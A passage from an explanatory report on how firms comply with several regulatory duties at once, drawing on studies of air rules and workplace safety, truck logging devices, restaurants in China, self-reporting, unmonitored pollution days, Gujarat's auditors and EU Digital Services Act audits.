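Effah and colleagues give smaller increases than these, 31% to 91%, because they read their regression coefficients directly as percentages. In the type of regression they used, a coefficient of 0.913 means violations are multiplied by e^0.913, or about 2.5, an increase of 149%. The ranges in the table come from versions of the regression with different control variables.

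In all three cases, safety trends at the two groups of plants were similar before the rule changed and diverged afterwards. This is much better evidence of a causal effect than either of Liu's estimates from inspections, because safety is unlikely to have worsened at the affected plants by coincidence after three unrelated changes in environmental law.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Effah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the revisions to the ozone standard, they estimated 1.6 times as many violations in one version and 8.5 times as many in another, which had more controls and a smaller sample. They labelled their May 2024 paper "very preliminary".

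Uneven detection could also distort the results, because they are based on violations that OSHA recorded. This matters most for the California analysis, because the state runs its own workplace-safety agency. If that agency became stricter in 2013, recorded violations would have risen at the Californian plants and not at the others, as they did. The other two analyses cover counties in many states, so a change at one agency is less likely to explain their results.

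The results fit well with a shortage of money as the cause. When a county breached an air standard, safety violations rose by about 90% at plants owned by smaller firms but did not change significantly at those owned by larger firms. Violations rose by about 53% at privately owned firms and by only 2% at firms listed on the stock market, which can raise money more easily. In the model, k would be positive for firms short of money and close to zero for the rest.

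Effah and colleagues also found that the affected firms employed about a third fewer safety staff than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms. This is the most direct sign that firms took effort away from safety. But it rests on at most 127 observations, very few for a regression that controls for differences between plants and between industries in each year.

Firms have a financial reason to favor environmental compliance over safety. According to Effah and colleagues, the maximum penalty for a serious safety violation in 2024 was $16,131, while the average environmental penalty between 2000 and 2021 was more than $1.6 million. Comparing a maximum with an average is crude, but the gap is about a hundredfold. Neglecting safety also doesn't always cause an accident, so a manager who cuts the safety budget may see no consequences for years.

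Safety could also get worse without any loss of effort. To meet the air standards, a firm can install a tall flare that burns off waste gases. Workers then have to learn new routines, and they face a new danger from burning liquid falling to the ground. The firm could therefore break more safety rules even if it spends as much on safety as before. The remedy would then be training and careful planning, and higher safety fines might not achieve much.

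To test this explanation, Effah and colleagues used applications for environmental patents as a sign that a firm had changed how it operated. Safety violations rose by about 186% at firms with many applications and by about 142% at firms with few, though the second estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. They take the comparison as support for the idea that new equipment causes violations. But the two estimates are close, and each comes from fewer than 370 observations, so the case for limited money as the explanation is considerably stronger.

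### Driving hours and speeding

Substitution can occur even without a limited budget. Truck drivers in the United States may drive only a limited number of hours before they must rest. Many used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all trucks have had to carry an electronic device that records the hours automatically but does not prevent speeding.

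Suppose a driver has a 700-mile route and an 11-hour driving limit. The trip takes 11 hours and 40 minutes at an average of 60 miles an hour. With a paper logbook, the driver could finish the trip and write down 11 hours. With an electronic device, the driver can either stop short of the destination or raise the average speed to 65, which cuts the trip to 10 hours and 46 minutes. Obeying the hours limit makes it harder to obey the speed limit, so k is positive.

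*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether drivers responded this way. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. It compared smaller companies, which had mostly waited to install the devices until the law required them, with a control group of eight large companies that had installed them years earlier and for which the new requirement changed little.

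At companies with a single truck, violations of the driving-hours rules fell by 43%, while violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. The fall in hours violations is probably real, because the devices are harder to cheat than paper logbooks. The true fall may be larger, since inspectors must have missed some false entries in the old logbooks.

Enforcement also mattered. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article in MHL News, reported that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the requirement began, and by more than 50% once regulators enforced it strictly. Unsafe driving increased in both periods, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. It rose among companies of every size, which suggests that the electronic logging devices were not the only cause, but it rose more among the small and medium-sized companies that had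 not used the devices before.

The comparison depends on small and large companies otherwise having similar trends. For example, if pay per mile rose more for independent drivers than for employees of large companies in 2018, independent drivers would have had an extra reason to speed, with or without a new device in the cab.

The government expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that crashes rose by 11.6% among the smallest companies and by 9% among those with two to 20 trucks. In their published paper, Scott and colleagues conclude more cautiously that crashes at small companies did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. If drivers had simply become more law-abiding, crashes should have fallen.

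A trucking company's record on driving hours may therefore have become a worse guide to how safely its drivers drive. Before the devices, a small company with few hours violations may have had careful drivers, or drivers who lied about their hours. Once the devices recorded hours, a company could have a clean hours record while its drivers sped to make up the time.

### Effects on one firm and differences between firms

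American paper mills with better safety records also complied more often with air rules. This finding and the evidence on climate rules can both be true. The paper-mill study compared one mill with another, while Effah and colleagues estimated the causal effect of stricter air rules on safety at the same plant. That effect can be negative even when the association across mills is positive.

In an example of the two-duty model, two firms both have a k of 0.5. The careful firm's managers worry more about being caught, so each unit of effort on either duty is worth 2 to them, compared with 1 at the careless firm. A regulator then gets tougher on duty 1, which raises b₁ by 0.5 at both firms.

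| Firm | Effort on duty 1, before and after | Effort on duty 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.33, then 2.00 | 1.33, then 1.00 |
| Careless | 0.67, then 1.33 | 0.67, then 0.33 |

Both firms reduce their effort on duty 2 by a third of a unit, so the causal effect is negative. The association between firms is still positive, because the careful firm does more than the careless one on both duties, before and after the change. A regulator who inspects firms with bad records on duty 1 would therefore find the firm that neglects duty 2, but enforcing duty 1 more strictly would not improve compliance with duty 2.

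The signs can also be reversed. Suppose that k is −0.5 and that two firms answer to different local regulators. At the first firm, b₁ is 3 and b₂ is 1. At the second, they are 1 and 3. The first firm puts 4.67 units of effort into duty 1 and 3.33 into duty 2, and the second does the opposite. Stricter enforcement of either duty would increase effort on both at each firm, but comparing the two firms would suggest that firms neglect one duty to meet the other.

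Enforcement can also remove a useful association if it falls on only some firms. In the example with the careful and the careless firm, suppose the regulator gets tougher on duty 1 only at the careless firm, because of its bad record. The careless firm raises its effort on duty 1 to 1.33, the same as the careful firm's, and lets its effort on duty 2 fall to 0.33, a quarter of the careful firm's. The regulator can then no longer use the record on duty 1 to tell which firm is neglecting duty 2, even though the gap between the firms on duty 2 has grown.

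With a negative k, the same crackdown would also improve the careless firm's compliance with duty 2. A regulator who uses one duty to judge compliance with another therefore needs to know how firms came to comply. A good record achieved without special attention may be a sign of good management. A record that improved only after repeated inspections is weaker evidence of this, and if the two duties compete for the same money or time, it may be a reason to check the other duty sooner.

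## Choosing which rules to obey

A firm with enough money and staff to follow every rule may still break some because of what its managers think of them. A factory might pay for expensive air filters but refuse to fill in a ten-minute form. Competition for limited effort can't explain the refusal, because the form takes almost no effort.

### Three accounts of violation

In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz drew on interviews with American regulators and companies to set out three accounts of why firms break rules. A calculating firm breaks a rule when it expects to profit from doing so, as in the expected-penalty account. A disagreeing firm finds a rule unreasonable and breaks it on principle. An incompetent firm means to comply, but it doesn't know what the rule requires or can't get its staff to follow it.

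| Kind of firm | Duties it breaks | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Those that cost more than the expected penalty | Higher fines or more inspections for the duty it breaks |
| Disagreeing | Those it finds unreasonable, including cheap ones | A convincing explanation, or a better rule |
| Incompetent | Complicated or unfamiliar ones, even where a breach saves nothing | Advice, training or a simpler rule |

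Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement can backfire when regulators misjudge why a firm broke a rule. A confused firm won't learn what to do from a heavy fine, and a firm that already thinks the rule is foolish may become more resistant.

The accounts also differ on whether one violation predicts another. Calculating firms will nearly all meet a duty that is cheap and closely watched, so their records on it vary too little to predict other violations. Their violations of two duties should be correlated mainly when both duties are costly to meet and hard to check.

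If half of an industry thinks a paperwork rule is pointless, many firms could break it, but their violations would be little evidence of general carelessness. In the latent-trait model, such a rule has a high β and a low α. But managers who also lose respect for the regulator might start to break its other rules, while still obeying other agencies.

Incompetence should make compliance with one complicated duty predict compliance with others. It should also cause mistakes in both directions. A confused company may fail to report an incident that the law covers and report one that it doesn't. A calculating company gains nothing from unnecessary reports, so a company that files many of them and still misses required ones is probably confused.

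A regulator could test the accounts by randomly sending each firm a letter that warns of extra inspections, explains why the rule exists, or gives step-by-step instructions. The results would need careful interpretation, because a warning also reminds forgetful firms about the rule. In an American survey of 233 firms, news of penalties elsewhere mainly reminded managers to check their own compliance and reassured them that competitors who cheated would probably not get away with it.

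Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) followed up that survey in *Motivating Management* by interviewing managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies about their environmental and safety improvements. Among the electroplaters, which were mostly small, 90% thought fines and prison sentences were a powerful motive in their industry, and 60% thought a company had to comply or close. Large firms worried much less about penalties. Most of the chemical companies that cared about their reputation did much more than the law required, partly to keep the public's acceptance. Almost half of all the managers also gave moral reasons for complying.

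These motives often overlapped, which makes it hard to sort whole companies into Kagan and Scholz's categories. The interviews are also better evidence about compliance than about violations. Gunningham and his colleagues asked managers about the improvements they were proudest of, and few managers would volunteer that they had broken a rule because they thought it was worth the fine.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that regulators should allow for different motives among firms and among the people inside each firm. They prefer a regulator that is quick to respond to bad conduct but willing to forgive over one that always punishes or always persuades.

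If they are right, a single company can fit all three accounts. The finance director may weigh up the fines, the plant manager may think the noise rules are silly, and the new safety officer may not know the deadline for reporting accidents. Knowing why the company broke one rule would then be little help in predicting which others it breaks.

### Two restaurants in China

Studying how a business deals with many rules at once requires observing it on ordinary days. For *Compliance Dynamism* (2019), Wu and van Rooij studied two small restaurants in a city in south-western China, where Wu worked as a waitress at various times between May 2011 and September 2013. The owners and staff knew she was doing research. She also held 26 long interviews, which covered the period before the restaurants opened.

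Wu and van Rooij picked the restaurants because their owners were so different. The owner of the "Idealist" cared about healthy food and the environment, while the owner of the "Profit-Maximizer" cared about cutting costs.

| Duty | Idealist | Profit-Maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Have enough fire extinguishers | Bought six when it needed four | Bought two when it needed six |
| Clean the cooking smoke | Installed a purifier with more capacity than required | Installed a purifier but ran it only for inspectors |
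| Disinfect the dishes | Did the small plates but not the large ones | Bought in some disinfected tableware but did not disinfect the rest |
| Keep a disinfection log | Faked it | Faked it |
| Get health checks for staff | Did so at opening, but skipped some later hires | Obtained certificates through contacts, without the checks |

The owners' attitudes predict fairly well what equipment they bought, but not at all how they kept the log. An inspector who saw the Idealist's two spare fire extinguishers might reasonably, but wrongly, have trusted its hygiene records.

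Even a single violation could fit more than one explanation. The Profit-Maximizer's owner saved money by leaving the purifier off and knew that inspections were unlikely. He also saw the environmental licence as a way for the agency to raise money, which is closer to principled disagreement.

The Idealist's owner, by contrast, broke the law partly because she misunderstood how officials applied it. She had already met the requirements for a fire licence when other restaurant owners convinced her that she would need to bribe the inspectors. She offered a bribe, but the inspectors refused it and gave her the licence anyway. Later, afraid that her waste water would fail a test, she sent in a sample of tap water instead.

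Compliance with the same rule also changed over time. The Profit-Maximizer installed its purifier to get an environmental licence, stopped using it once the restaurant opened, and forged a new licence when the first one expired after three years. When inspectors told the owner to label the kitchen containers, he did so at once, but the labels gradually washed off and he never replaced them.

Some of the changes improved compliance. The Idealist used to slaughter its own pigs and buy false quarantine certificates for the pork. When butchers became harder and more expensive to hire, it started sending the pigs to the official slaughterhouse, which provided real certificates. Neither enforcement nor the owner's principles had changed.

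The Profit-Maximizer's owner provides the most useful observation for predicting compliance with one duty from compliance with another. To get a catering licence, he replaced a stone kitchen counter with a steel one, at considerable cost, and then noticed that no inspector ever came to look at it. When he applied for a fire licence, he checked with other owners that the fire inspectors wouldn't visit either. He then photographed his two extinguishers in several places to make them look like six.

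This owner used his experience with one duty to estimate p, the chance of detection, for another. Lax enforcement of one rule can therefore reduce compliance with a different rule, even at a firm that complies only when it expects to save money by doing so. This is a positive cross-programme effect, since stricter checks on the counter might have led him to buy more extinguishers.

The two restaurants show that a business can exceed one legal requirement while faking compliance with another, but not how common this is. Wu and van Rooij did not choose them at random, and even in a random pair, both restaurants would have faked logs about 5% of the time if only 22% of all restaurants faked them. Wu and van Rooij expect compliance to vary even more at larger businesses, but that is a guess. Large companies face more rules, but they can also employ people solely to follow them.

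### Visible procedures and actual practice

*Symbolic compliance* means adopting a procedure that outsiders can see while leaving everyday practice unchanged. A researcher has to measure both the procedure and the practice to detect it. Most studies of inspection records can't do this, but Wu could see that the Profit-Maximizer had a purifier that nobody switched on.

The rule on disinfecting dishes required a restaurant to have the equipment, disinfect all its dishes before each use, and fill in the log. Both restaurants had the equipment, and the Idealist's was better than the law required. Both had a completed log, but the entries were false. Neither disinfected all its dishes, which was the only part of the rule that protected the customers.

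A calculating firm has a reason to comply symbolically, since p is high for the equipment and low for its use. But firms can also comply symbolically without intending to deceive anyone. In Lauren Edelman's theory, companies help decide what a vague law means when they design procedures to follow it. Managers may then believe that the procedure is what the law requires.

*The organizational dynamics of compliance with the UK Modern Slavery Act* applies this theory to ten large British-listed food and tobacco companies, using their published statements on modern slavery and interviews with businesses, campaigners and officials. It describes how compliance professionals interpret ambiguous rules and design the company's response. Statements and interviews are good evidence of how a company comes to define compliance, but on their own they can't establish whether fewer people work under duress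 at its suppliers.

Symbolic compliance can also make a once-useful sign of good conduct worthless. Suppose that 40 of 100 restaurants clean their smoke every day. Before the law requires a purifier, those 40 own one, and so do ten others that rarely use it. An inspector who finds a purifier can be 80% sure that the restaurant cleans its smoke every day, and one who finds none can be certain that it doesn't. The law then makes all 100 install a purifier, but the other 60 usually leave theirs off. An inspector who finds a purifier can now be only 40% sure that the restaurant cleans its smoke every day.

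In this example, the law has removed the difference the inspector relied on, without making any restaurant's smoke dirtier. The same could happen with AI developers' safety frameworks, which the major companies were publishing before California required them.

### Good works and later harm

Complying with one duty could also make people more willing to breach another. *Moral licensing* is the idea that people who have recently behaved well feel entitled to behave less well afterwards. Executives who are proud of their company's environmental record, for example, might feel freer to treat its workers badly.

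Famous cases seem to fit this pattern, but they are famous because they ended in scandal. Generous companies that go on to obey the law rarely become case studies. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* mentions Volkswagen, which had publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its misconduct came to light, and Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist.

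Ormiston and Wong's *License to Ill* (2013) tested the idea on 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500 list whose chief executives received a fair amount of press coverage. Nealon, in an article for the University of California, reports that companies that took more socially responsible actions later took more irresponsible ones, with roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. The tendency was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

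The five-to-one ratio is an average, and differences in company size or publicity could produce it even if executives don't count their good deeds. A huge company with a famous chief executive has more chances to do both good and harm, and more journalists watching it. This explanation is hard to rule out with only 49 companies, all chosen for their press coverage.

Companies could also do good to make up for harm they have already done. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested this *offsetting* on 2,914 American companies from 1991 to 2005. They used annual ratings by the research firm KLD, which recorded each company's strengths (such as generous giving) and concerns (such as high emissions). When a company's concerns rose by one standard deviation, its strengths were about 0.1 standard deviations higher the next year.

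Companies made amends in different areas depending on the problem. Environmental concerns led to more environmental strengths. Governance concerns, such as excessive executive pay, were followed by improvements of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations in each of five other areas, including community work and the environment, but not in governance itself. Kotchen and Moon suggest that the people responsible for governance preferred compensating elsewhere to reforming it.

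The study compares each company with itself, which controls for lasting differences in size and fame but not for changes in attention. KLD relied partly on media reports, so a year of heavy press coverage could add both strengths and concerns to a company's record. Kotchen and Moon also found similar estimates when they compared strengths and concerns in the same year, so the timing is only weak evidence of which caused which. They called the relationship causal in their working paper, but they don't use that word in the abstract of the published version (Kotchen and Moon 2012).

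Better evidence for offsetting comes from a study by Muller and Kräussl, which Kotchen and Moon cite. After Hurricane Katrina, companies with poor social reputations suffered worse stock returns and were more likely to donate to the relief effort. The companies didn't choose when the hurricane would strike, and their bad reputations came before the donations.

Offsetting and licensing could both be true, since a company could do harm, make amends and then relax. *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* tests them together by comparing each company's social performance with a target based on its own past performance and that of its competitors. Companies that fell short of the target tended to do more good and less harm the next year, as offsetting predicts, while those that exceeded it tended to do the opposite, as licensing predicts.

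Luck could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a company's score is usually 50 but reaches 60 in a year when nothing goes wrong. The next year it will probably be close to 50 again, even if no manager feels entitled. An alternative measure of harm in the paper's *Supplementary Document* shows a similar reversal. For every point by which a company's risk score was better than expected, it worsened by about 1.06 points the following year, slightly more than a full return to the expected level.

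Luck doesn't so easily explain why licensing was weaker at companies with many short-term investors, who limit managers' freedom. The paper also reports experiments in which improving the firm's image improved managers' self-image, which led them to make less responsible choices. The experiments avoid the problem of luck, but a choice in an experiment has much smaller consequences than a real decision to break the law.

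All of this research is about good works that are mostly voluntary. Nealon describes corporate responsibility as conduct beyond what the law requires, such as donations and flexible working hours. Many of KLD's concerns, such as selling alcohol or paying executives too much, are also legal. So a company can score well without complying with a particular law, or score badly without breaking any.

Moral licensing may be weaker between legal duties, because managers are less likely to feel proud of filing a tax return than of giving to a hospital. Where Wu and van Rooij could trace the Idealist restaurant owner's reasons for cheating, as with the bribes and the tap water, she was afraid of being refused a licence and didn't appear to feel that she had earned the right to cheat, though the restaurant's spare fire extinguishers and faked log might suggest licensing.

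## Why reporting and audit duties are a special case

Complying with a reporting duty can expose a breach of another duty. A factory that reports a chemical spill, for example, may be admitting that it stored the chemical badly, whereas installing a guard rail reveals nothing about its waste water. The firms with the most to report therefore have the strongest reason not to report. An audit can also expose a breach, although the firm often chooses the auditor.

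### The decision to report

Suppose that a firm has already broken a safety rule and must report the breach. If it reports, it pays a fine of 100. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of a 400 fine for the breach and a 20% chance of a 150 fine for not reporting. (The second chance can be higher because a leaked email may prove that managers knew of a problem without proving what caused it.)

| Choice | Expected fine for the breach | Expected fine for not reporting | Total |
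|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stay silent, with a 20% chance of a fine for not reporting | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Stay silent, with a 50% chance of a fine for not reporting | 40 | 75 | 115 |

At 20%, silence is cheaper, so the firm says nothing. At 50% it reports. The switch comes at 40%, where both choices cost 100.

Stricter enforcement of the reporting duty can also prevent the safety breach. A firm still deciding whether to break the safety rule expects to pay the lower total, which is 70 in the first case and 100 in the second. This positive cross-programme effect requires no extra safety inspections.

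The two duties are also linked because a firm can fail to report a breach only if it has committed one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms break the safety rule and 60 of them report it. The regulator fines 28 of the other 140 for not reporting, and fines 14 of those 28 for the breach as well.

| Firms | Number | Safety rule | Reporting duty | Firms with a violation on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
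| No breach | 800 | Kept | Nothing to report | 0 |
| Reported breach | 60 | Broken | Kept | 60 |
| Hidden breach | 140 | Broken | Broken | 28 |

Every firm that broke the reporting duty also broke the safety rule, so the true link is as strong as it could be. But in the public record, all 60 firms that reported their safety breach have a violation, while 112 of the 140 that broke both duties have none. The record also overstates how often firms that break the safety rule report it. Of the 74 firms with a safety breach on record, 81% reported it, compared with 30% of all 200 that broke the rule.

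Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the fine for those who report should be. In their basic model, a violator reports if

r ≤ p × s

where r is the fine after a report, p is the chance that the regulator examines someone who hasn't reported, and s is the fine if the examination finds a violation. They show that the regulator should set r equal to p × s. Violators then report, and breaking the rule costs them as much as before, so the change doesn't encourage more violations. The regulator also saves money, because it has no need to examine anyone who has confessed. If it examines 10% of the 1,000 firms in the example, it needs 100 examinations when nobody reports, but only 80 when all 200 violators do.

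In the worked decision, this approach would cut the fine for firms that report from 100 to 70. Firms would report, but a breach would still cost them only 70. Raising the chance of a fine for silence to 50% would also get firms to report and would raise the cost of a breach to 100, but the regulator would have to pay for the extra detection.

At the optimum in Kaplow and Shavell's model, every violator reports and nobody else does, so a firm that files no report has committed no violation. But the model assumes that violators know what they have done. A large company may have to search for its violations, and it can decide not to. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities. The paper also points out that a search creates documents that a court can demand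 and information that employees can leak. A duty to report whatever the firm discovers, such as California's 15-day rule for AI incidents, can therefore give a firm a reason to search less.

### What firms admit to

Since 1995, the EPA has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. If a company found the violation through a systematic audit, the agency can waive the whole punitive part of the fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations companies disclosed under this policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations the EPA found through normal enforcement.

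| Type of violation | Disclosed by companies | Found by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

The telecommunications company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Fines before any reduction were also lower for the disclosed violations, which suggests they were less serious.

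Most of the disclosed violations are about paperwork even without the three large cases that account for 1,493 of them. If all 1,493 were about paperwork, roughly 85% of the rest would be too. A stronger objection to the percentages is that the policy excludes violations that caused or could cause serious harm, which keeps out some of the worst emissions whether or not companies would have disclosed them. Still, a company's disclosure of a missing form is little evidence that it would also disclose a leak.

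### Do firms that report behave better afterwards?

EPA inspectors interviewed for *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One said she would be less suspicious of a facility that had reported itself, while another would be more suspicious, reasoning that a facility that makes one mistake probably makes others.

Toffel and Short examined 688 facilities that had disclosed violations under the EPA's policy. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed violations but had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. Toffel and Short then compared how the two groups changed after the disclosure.

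| Facilities that disclosed | Change in accidental toxic releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No recent violations or enforcement actions on record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one on record | No clear change | No clear change |

On average, then, the less suspicious inspector was right, but the improvement was clear only at facilities that already had a clean record. The difference between the two groups' accident results was significant only at the 10% level. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also concludes that firms that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention elsewhere.

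The accident figures come from the Toxic Release Inventory, which facilities fill in themselves. A facility that stopped reporting its accidents would look the same as one that stopped having them, and inspectors had begun visiting less often. These data can't rule out underreporting, though it seems unlikely that managers would become more secretive just after volunteering a violation.

The facilities also chose to disclose, so disclosure may be a sign of improvement rather than its cause. For example, a new environmental manager might both disclose old violations and repair the tanks. A regulator can still use that sign to decide where to send inspectors, but a law that makes everyone report could remove it, just as requiring purifiers did in the restaurant example. Even voluntary disclosures can be a response to pressure. Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were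 more likely to disclose after heavier scrutiny from regulators, as the worked decision predicts.

### Pollution on unwatched days

A record can mislead even when every measurement in it is accurate. Under the Clean Air Act, American counties must keep particle pollution below national limits. To save money, many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance.

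*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution on all six days of the sampling cycle around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day. When a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

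The monitoring calendar is almost certainly the cause, because hardly anything else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle. The average gap is small, and no gap was detectable when a county's pollution was far below the annual limit. But the gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the limit, so the record was least reliable in the places most likely to break the law.

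These results aren't direct evidence of cheating by firms, because the limits apply to counties. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public pollution warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. But large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and could cut production for a day.

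More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that took samples every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs that some of these areas still timed their pollution. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. A random schedule would also make timing harder but would be more difficult to run.

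Switching a monitor off when pollution is high keeps that pollution out of the record, much as polluting on unmonitored days does. Mu, Rubin and Zou studied a monitor in Jersey City and found that its sampling rate fell by 33% on days when the city issued a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Some monitors may break down more often in dirty air, so the pattern justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that anyone hid pollution. A researcher who drops the missing days, or fills them with the average of the others, will make these areas look cleaner than they were.

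### Auditors in Gujarat

Audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did not make it harder for firms to hide breaches, even though somebody outside the firm took the measurements and wrote the report. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and sends the results to the state regulator.

The system's formal rules were strict. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking them all.

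Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. The others faced four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit.
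- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The first two rows below show rounded results from these checks. The third row is the second divided by the first, on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

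| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Most passes that could be true | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a regulator who ignored the audits and assumed that every plant complied would have been right about 56% of readings. A regulator who trusted only the readings that passed would have been right about 66% of them at most. For airborne particles the audits were nearly worthless, since the auditors passed 93% of plants while the engineers passed only 41%. Most of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

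The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. An auditor's honesty at one plant was therefore a poor predictor of its honesty at another.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise this figure, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants made most of the reductions. Counting only violations would therefore have shown no significant effect of honest audits on the plants.

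Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't determine how much each one contributed. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The result also doesn't show that random assignment would be enough by itself, since an auditor who faces no checks can still take a bribe from a plant it was randomly assigned to.

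### What an audit can certify

The auditors in Gujarat had to measure an outcome, the pollution leaving the plant, but many audits check something easier to measure. The examples below are for an online platform that must handle users' reports of illegal content.

| What the auditor certifies | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The platform has published a procedure for handling reports | Whether the staff follow it |
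| Staff followed a procedure | Moderators reviewed a sample of reports within the promised time | Whether they made the right decisions |
| The firm achieved an outcome | Illegal content came down and legal content stayed up | Whether this also holds outside the sample |

A firm that complies only symbolically can pass a document check without changing anything else. A procedure check is harder to pass, but it can still miss a bad procedure that staff follow perfectly. Outcome checks come closest to measuring what most rules are meant to achieve, but they are expensive, and for rare disasters they may be impossible. For example, if an AI developer's model weights haven't yet been stolen, the reason may be good security, or it may be that no determined thief has tried.

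So the passes in an audit that covers several duties may not all mean the same thing. If a firm passes nine checks of its documents and one check of an outcome, the nine document passes are weak evidence about the outcome.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. A service that the European Commission has designated as very large, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges each obligation separately, giving an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). X's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), for example, lists conclusions for individual parts of the law's articles.

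*From regulation to reality*, an article in the Dutch magazine Compact, gives the overall results for the first round, and a later Compact article gives those for the second. The opinions on individual duties come from the audit firm KPMG (2026).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall result | 18 | 19 |
| Positive opinions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
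| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every service failed overall, although auditors gave negative opinions on few individual duties. This is expected if one failure is enough for a negative overall result. A service with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one has about a 95% chance of failing at least one. The overall result therefore barely distinguishes a service with one minor failure from a service that fails every duty.

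The opinions on individual duties are much more useful. A researcher could put them in a table of platforms and duties and test whether the platforms that fail on advertising also fail on protecting children. Targeting is less of a problem than with inspections, because every very large service needs an audit, whatever its record. But the sample is tiny, and a strict auditor, like a thorough inspector, could make failures look linked. The table would also have many blanks, because an average of 109 obligations per service were outside the audit's scope in the first round, according to Deloitte.

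Deloitte found that the best first-round results were for formal duties, such as providing a point of contact and meeting a requirement about the platform's compliance department. In the second round, KPMG found the most negative audit opinions on content moderation. This fits the idea that firms pass more easily when the auditor only has to confirm that something exists. But platforms also continued to struggle with their transparency reports, so a reporting duty isn't necessarily easy to meet. It may require a platform to collect data it has never collected before.

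Passes at different platforms are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some platforms defined their own benchmarks for compliance, and Deloitte found that platforms interpreted the law's terms differently. A platform with a low standard can therefore pass where one with a stricter standard fails. The rise in positive opinions from 72% to 79% might reflect better compliance, easier benchmarks or a different mix of services and duties.

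The platforms also choose their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical, including about duties the Commission was already investigating. X hired BDO for the next audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets the switch as a way to avoid acting on the criticism. Companies also change auditors over price or workload, and one case can't establish X's motive, but other auditors will have noticed that X replaced a critical auditor.

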